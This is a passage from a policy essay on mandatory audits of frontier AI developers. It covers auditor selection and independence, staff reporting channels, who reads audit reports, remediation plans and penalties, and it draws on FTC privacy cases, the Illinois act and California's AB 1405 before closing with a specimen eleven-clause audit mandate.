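For the most capable models, the auditor could confirm the sign-off before release, which would remove the wait. The FTC's similar plan for Meta drew the objection that the assessor would control every launch. That objection is weaker if the auditor checks only that the required tests and signature exist, and if the developer may proceed when the auditor misses a short deadline. No case provides evidence on how well this would work.

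### A channel for staff

Employees often know what a company's records leave out, which is a reason to give them a channel to the auditor. A whistleblower set off the LifeLock case, and Twitter's former security chief contradicted EY's clean report within a year. It isn't publicly known whether either had first approached an assessor. One of these examples rests on allegations that haven't been tested in court, and the two don't show how often staff would use such a channel.

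According to Levi and colleagues, large developers in Illinois must provide an anonymous internal process for reporting concerns and may not retaliate against certain employees who disclose violations. This protection covers only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who noticed that a model had been deployed early might not qualify. The audit clause also doesn't give staff a way to report concerns to the auditor.

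*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends protected channels and even rewards for people who reveal that a company has withheld evidence. Rewards could attract weak or malicious claims, and auditors are too scarce to investigate every complaint. The FTC's order against Herbalife offers a more modest model. Gray notes that it required the company to investigate each complaint about its compliance and tell the complainant the result. An AI auditor could keep a confidential log of the reports it receives and its response to each, which the regulator could inspect.

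Employees of the audit firm also need protection when they report wrongdoing. A junior auditor may, for example, see a superior accept a plan to fix a problem as proof that it was fixed. Under California's AB 1405, a registered auditor may not stop its employees from reporting wrongdoing or punish them for it, and a firm that does either can be removed from the registry, according to CalMatters.

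### Who reads the report

The regulator should receive the full report directly from the auditor. Only one example supports this, but it is clear. The FTC's 2023 case against Meta depended on Protiviti's full report.

Lawmakers could address concerns about secrecy by restricting full audit reports to officials with a specific need to know. The Illinois act already does this for developers' reports on internal use, in addition to its exemptions from public records requests. Some material, such as instructions for defeating a safeguard, might still be too dangerous to send, but officials could read it at the developer's offices.

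An independent reviewer can check redactions that the public can't. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes how METR read the unredacted version of a safety document and could then say publicly whether the company's redactions were reasonable. No privacy assessor is known to have done this. It would take an auditor little extra work, since the auditor has already read the full text. The paper also proposes that auditors confirm that a company's published summary is fair.

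The developer should have a chance to correct factual errors in the report before publication. It could also use that chance to press for softer wording, so the auditor should record every change the developer requests and send that record to the regulator with the report.

### What follows a finding

An accurate report achieves little if nobody acts on it. Gujarat's industrial plants cut pollution mainly where a penalty was likely, which is fairly strong evidence for this. Meta's dispute with the FTC has outlasted the privacy program that Protiviti first examined. The Illinois audit clause calls for recommendations but doesn't require the developer to follow them.

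Gray describes a practical alternative, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2016 order requiring the payments company Dwolla to undergo a data security audit. Dwolla then had to write a plan to fix what the auditor found and submit it for approval with the audit report. The bureau assumed that a thorough audit would find some faults at any company. This approach answers Meta's objection that the FTC was treating ordinary gaps as violations, because a gap would become a violation only if the company failed to carry out the plan.

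Specific instructions are easier to follow up, but they don't guarantee protection. Gray reports that Ireland's data protection regulator required 45 detailed privacy changes at Facebook after its reviews in 2011 and 2012. Aleksandr Kogan was still able to collect Facebook users' data in 2014.

The law should also address delay by the regulator. It could set a deadline for officials to approve or reject a plan, and require the next auditor to report on every unresolved finding. Meeting deadlines would require a larger staff than the FTC had, which is another reason for a levy.

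It is easier to establish that a model lacks its required sign-off than that a program has a gap, so the developer could be required to suspend such a model until an executive has reviewed the safeguards. Suspension might disrupt many customers, so the regulator should be able to grant a short exception. The privacy cases provide no evidence for automatic suspension, and the case for it depends on how dangerous one thinks such a model could be.

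Penalties must also be high enough that skipping an audit costs more than having one. Under the Illinois act, the maximum penalty for skipping a first required audit is $1 million, and an AAL-2 audit would cost at least that much. A developer that cared only about money would therefore lose nothing by skipping its first audit, although later penalties are higher. A penalty linked to revenue would avoid this problem.

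### What a clean report is worth

A clean report should not prevent the government from bringing a case. LifeLock's certificates and X's attempt to use FTI's report to escape the order it was under show how companies may try to use such a report, but no court has ruled on either argument. This term therefore rests mostly on a judgment that legal protection would reward developers for finding lenient auditors.

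Some legislators have considered protecting developers from liability in exchange for less than an audit. Under a separate bill before the Illinois General Assembly, a developer that met conditions such as publishing a safety protocol would be liable for critical harms only if it caused them intentionally or recklessly. A merely careless developer could escape liability. *Frontier AI Auditing* takes no general position on liability shields, but warns that granting a broad one in exchange for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off.

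Developers can reply that they have little reason to cooperate with an audit that can only hurt them. To give them a reason, the law could reward disclosure instead of a clean result. Gray mentions an FTC program in which funeral homes that break the agency's sales rules accept a review and training, and usually pay less than they would in court penalties. A developer that promptly reported its own missed sign-off could similarly face a lower penalty. Meta's complaint that the FTC used the company's self-reported errors against it is some evidence that such a reward is necessary.

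Auditors may also need limited protection from liability. They have far less money than the companies they examine, and *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that fear of lawsuits could lead them to turn down the riskiest clients. It suggests protecting good-faith work that follows established best practices, as long as someone remains liable for harm that the audit should have covered.

### A specimen mandate

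The numbers in these clauses are starting points. "Evidence" means that a trial or documented case, possibly from another field, supports the clause.

| Clause | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. The regulator draws the lead auditor at random from an approved list and pays a fixed fee from a levy on large frontier developers. | Evidence: the Gujarat trial, supported by the factory audits |
| 2. The regulator may dismiss the auditor only for written reasons, which the auditor may contest in court. The auditor attaches the regulator's instructions to its report. | Judgment, prompted by one witness in the Twitter case |
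| 3. The auditor applies the questions in this law and the developer's own framework, and reports serious risks that the framework omits and safeguards that the developer has weakened. | Evidence: Google and Facebook, though only Facebook offers a before-and-after comparison |
| 4. The audit covers every frontier model that the developer trains or uses, including models that outsiders cannot use. | Evidence for naming the models: Upromise. Judgment on internal use |
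| 5. No conclusion rests mainly on managers' statements. The auditor preserves its evidence for five years, and a second firm repeats a random 20% of its tests. | Evidence: Facebook, LifeLock and the Gujarat rechecks. Judgment on whether 20% suits AI |
| 6. The auditor checks every sign-off for a model above the threshold and compares the developer's list with computing records from another source. | Judgment, supported by the arithmetic of sampling |
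| 7. The auditor reports in full every year and checks sign-offs every quarter. A new model above the threshold or a serious incident triggers a review within 14 days. | Judgment, supported by the arithmetic of delay |
| 8. Current and former staff and contractors may speak to the auditor in confidence, and the developer may not punish them for it. | Limited evidence: LifeLock and Twitter |
| 9. The auditor sends the full report to the regulator and the developer's board on the same day. The developer publishes a redacted copy within 30 days, with the auditor's opinion of the redactions. | Evidence for sending the full report: Meta. Judgment on publication |
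| 10. The developer submits a plan to fix each finding within 30 days, and the regulator answers within 30 more. The developer suspends any model that lacks a required sign-off unless the regulator grants a short exception. | Evidence that consequences matter: Gujarat and Meta. Judgment on the deadlines and suspension |
| 11. A clean report does not prevent enforcement. A developer that promptly reports its own violation pays a lower penalty. | Judgment: no court has tested the question |
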